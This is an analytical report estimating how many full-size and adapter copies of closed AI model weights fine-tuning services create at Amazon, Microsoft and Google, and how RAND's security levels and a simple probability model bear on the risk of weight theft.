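| Full-size share of tuned models | Adapter sets | Full-size copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 59,400 | 600 |
| 5% | 57,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 60,000 |

In the 5% case, adapters make up 95% of the sets but little of the data. If each adapter is 0.39% of the size of its base model, as in the earlier matrix example, all 57,000 together take up about as much space as 220 complete models.

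The formula overestimates the number of copies if customers copy only the finished model to another region and leave the earlier checkpoints behind. In that case, each tuned model has four stored sets instead of six, and the platform has 38,000 adapter sets and 2,000 full-size copies. The formula underestimates the number for a Nova model that a customer trains on SageMaker and imports into Bedrock, if Amazon keeps both the original files and the imported version.

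None of the three hosts publishes what share of its customers' fine-tuned models are full-size copies. The share is probably highest at Amazon, which offers full fine-tuning of Nova. For Gemini it should be close to zero, if Google still stores adapters as it did in 2023. Azure's share could be at either end of the table's range, because Microsoft trains adapters but doesn't say whether it later merges them into full-size copies. If it started merging them, it could add thousands of full-size copies without any customer noticing.

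A full-size model adds one complete copy in memory for each group of machines that runs it. An adapter adds none if it shares a base model that is already running. But if 100 customers each reserve machines to run a base model with their own adapter, those machines hold at least 100 complete copies of the base model in memory, even though the host has stored no new full-size copy. Training jobs also load the base model into memory until they finish.

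### Published figures

The only public count of tuned models from these companies appears to be more than two years old. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's own service since August 2023. That is an average of between 20 and 500 models per organisation, so evidently many customers trained repeatedly.

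The figure counts trained models rather than stored files. It includes experiments that customers may have deleted, and it doesn't cover Azure or the other clouds. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced automatic checkpoints, one per epoch, so each later job would have stored more sets of weights. OpenAI called each checkpoint "full", which may mean only that it was complete enough to use. Many of the counted models were probably versions of GPT-3.5, so they have probably stopped working since.

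OpenAI had also met dozens of customers to discuss its deepest form of customisation, in which its own researchers would help to build the model. For Harvey, a legal software company, OpenAI changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. The result was almost certainly a full-size copy. Even if all of those dozens of customers had ordered one, these copies would make up less than 0.1% of the models trained. The full-size share could still have been much higher, because OpenAI didn't say whether its ordinary tuned models were full-size copies too.

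Later figures count other things. BusinessGhana's *AWS launches new Nova AI models* reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, gave a number for Nova's users in a December 2025 speech. OpenAI's *One in a million* (2025) gives a number for all of the company's customers. Microsoft's figures come from davevoutila's February 2026 post announcing longer support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
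|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December 2025 | Tens of thousands | Customers that use Nova, tuned or not |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | Over one million | Customers of any kind |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Hundreds | Customers that use tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Trillions | Tokens those tuned models have processed |

Google appears to have published no comparable number. Microsoft's figures are the most useful because they concern tuned models, but they don't show how many exist. If each of those hundreds of customers had trained as many models as OpenAI's customers did on average, Azure would hold between a few thousand and several hundred thousand. The token figure measures usage, and a few heavily used models could account for most of it.

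### Security guidance on the number of copies

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out five levels of security for valuable models. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should stop the most important operations of the most capable states. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and covers services that let customers fine-tune a model.

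RAND treats extra copies as a separate route to theft. Its examples include backups, checkpoints left over from training, and a temporary copy that a researcher forgets to delete. The security team may protect such a copy less well than the main one, or not know that it exists. RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights from a weaker copy, however good the rest of the developer's security is. In a similar case at Uber, attackers got user data from database backups in a less secure part of the company's systems.

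Its recommendations become stricter at each level:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most professional hackers looking for an easy target | Keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems; block stray copies or search for them regularly |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Use a small number of centrally managed locations; let no more than 20 people make copies; have several people, including a senior executive, approve deliberate copying |
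| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use |

These rules restrict where copies are kept and who makes them, but not how many there can be. The invented platform could therefore keep 3,000 full-size copies and still meet Level 2, provided they were all in the same well-guarded storage.

Level 3 would be much harder to reach. RAND recommends that people approve deliberate copying case by case, whereas a fine-tuning service makes a new set of weights whenever a customer submits a job. One approval can cover a number of copies fixed in advance, so a host could approve a quota of, say, 500. But nobody would then consider whether each customer's copy was necessary. Level 3 also rules out storing weights on machines shared with other organisations, as public clouds normally do.

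Adapters need less protection from the developer's point of view. RAND wrote that it wasn't clear whether a thief could do anything useful with 1% of a model's weights, and an adapter contains even less of the developer's work than such a fragment would.

RAND's later paper *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites designed for Level 5, with fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for general use. Such sites would be a poor fit for a service that takes in new training data from thousands of customers every day.

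Developers' policies can limit who holds the weights without limiting the number of copies. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That policy did not limit how many copies Microsoft could make. Amazon now sells GPT-6 models through Bedrock, so it presumably holds OpenAI weights too.

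### Whether more copies mean more risk

A host could reply that 3,000 copies in one vault are hardly more dangerous than one, because the same staff, software and permissions protect them all. An intruder who gets past those controls needs only one copy and gains little from the other 2,999.

That is correct if every possible failure exposes all the copies at once. Let s be the yearly chance of such a shared failure, and i the chance that someone steals a particular copy through a weakness of its own. With n copies, and if the individual weaknesses are independent of each other, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

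P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − i)ⁿ

Suppose s is 1%. The values of i below are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

| Chance of an individual weakness, i | P with 1 copy | P with 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.00% | 1.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 26.7% |

The disagreement is therefore about i. If i is truly negligible, the host is right, but a risk far too small to matter for one copy can dominate when there are thousands.

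Several features of the platforms keep i low. Automated systems store every tuned model in the same way, so no employee chooses where to put the file. Customers can't read the weight files, so a careless customer doesn't expose the base model. The platforms also encrypt forgotten copies to the same standard as copies in heavy use.

Other features raise the risk of theft. Copies in different regions depend on different buildings and staff. Files left in a SageMaker bucket after an import may get less attention than the version in use. Frequent legitimate copying also makes theft somewhat harder to notice, because one more copy of a full-size model looks less suspicious on a system that makes dozens a day than on one that makes two a year.

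Some defences also become weaker if a host applies them separately to each copy. RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds weights, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to take a one-terabyte model. But if 3,000 servers each held a copy and had their own limit, a thief who controlled them all could take a different piece from each and finish in about 35 days. The pieces would come from slightly different tuned models, so the result would be imperfect, but most of the weights would be close to the original. RAND avoids this problem by applying its limit to the servers' combined output. The three hosts don't say in their tuning guides whether they use such limits.

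The increase also matters less for a popular base model, which already runs on many machines in many regions, so a few hundred tuned versions may add little. It matters more for a retired base model on Azure, because fine-tuning is the reason its weights are still on Microsoft's servers.

In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres, on equipment that AWS calls AI Factories. Although this is not fine-tuning, it puts closed weights in buildings that customers control. AWS may protect the equipment well, but each site probably adds more risk than another hundred full-size files in an existing Amazon account.

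Amazon could lose much the same thing through any of the 3,000 full-size copies of Nova, but a customer is concerned only with the copies of its own model. For the retailer, those are the six sets that contain its assistant. It can reduce that number by deleting old checkpoints and regional copies it doesn't need.

### How close tunable models are to the frontier

The risk also depends on what the copies can do. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models "at the time of their development". GPT-4o may have qualified in 2024, and if it did, its age wouldn't disqualify it under that wording. But RAND also excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect, and one of its tests is whether a model's abilities endanger the public. An old model that thousands of newer ones outperform is less likely to meet that test.

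Microsoft came closest to offering a current frontier model for fine-tuning. Microsoft (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in December 2025, about four months after the date of the model's first version. GPT-5 has since fallen further behind the frontier. OpenAI plans to shut down the first version on its own service on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a replacement.

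Google has recently extended tuning to newer models. In April 2026, a customer asked on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June. At the time, customers couldn't tune any Gemini 3 model. On 20 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed tuning, checkpoints and continuous tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available. That model is newer than the Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's July sample code, but Google's platform already offered Gemini 4 models by November.

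Full-size copies are even rarer, because Amazon's Nova models are the only closed models known to allow full fine-tuning on the three platforms. Fine-tuning probably creates few or no stored full-size copies of the strongest closed models, unless Microsoft or Google merges adapters into the base model's weights.

### Whether use is rising or falling

In 2024, OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models, but in 2026 it began closing its own fine-tuning service. By May of that year, customers could tune only GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini there, according to a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Tessl, a software company, reported that OpenAI had emailed developers to explain the decision, and that the newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. Another forum user suspected that the reason was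 a shortage of processors.

The trend on Azure is less clear. After its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft described "growing demand for fine tuning" from businesses that build AI agents, citing Docusign, which cut its cost per document by more than half with tuned models. Some of OpenAI's direct customers may also have moved to Azure before Azure closed six OpenAI models to new tuning customers in October 2026. But Microsoft has added open-weight models to the same service, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, so fine-tuning on Azure could grow while the number of tuned closed models falls.

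Google's addition of Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that it expects more use, or at least wants to keep customers whose older models are retiring. Google also widened the choice of location, letting customers train the model through multi-region services in the United States or the European Union and run the tuned model there or worldwide. Google doesn't say how many stored copies this creates.

In late 2025, Amazon's *AWS simplifies model customization to help customers* (2025) announced reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, and Amazon launched Nova Forge the same week. VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path* reported that businesses were increasingly interested in custom models but often couldn't afford to build their own from scratch. Since then, Amazon has wound down much of the Nova range and released the open-weight Ergo. Herrera reported that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder,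 encouraged companies to fine-tune Ergo and build it into their products. Full-size copies of Ergo are very large, with 1.1 trillion weights each, but they contain no secrets because the model is open-weight.

These announcements show what customers can do, and a host's description of demand is partly advertising. The number of full-size copies could also rise while the number of tuned models falls. At Amazon, this would happen if many small customers stopped tuning and a few large ones took up Nova Forge.
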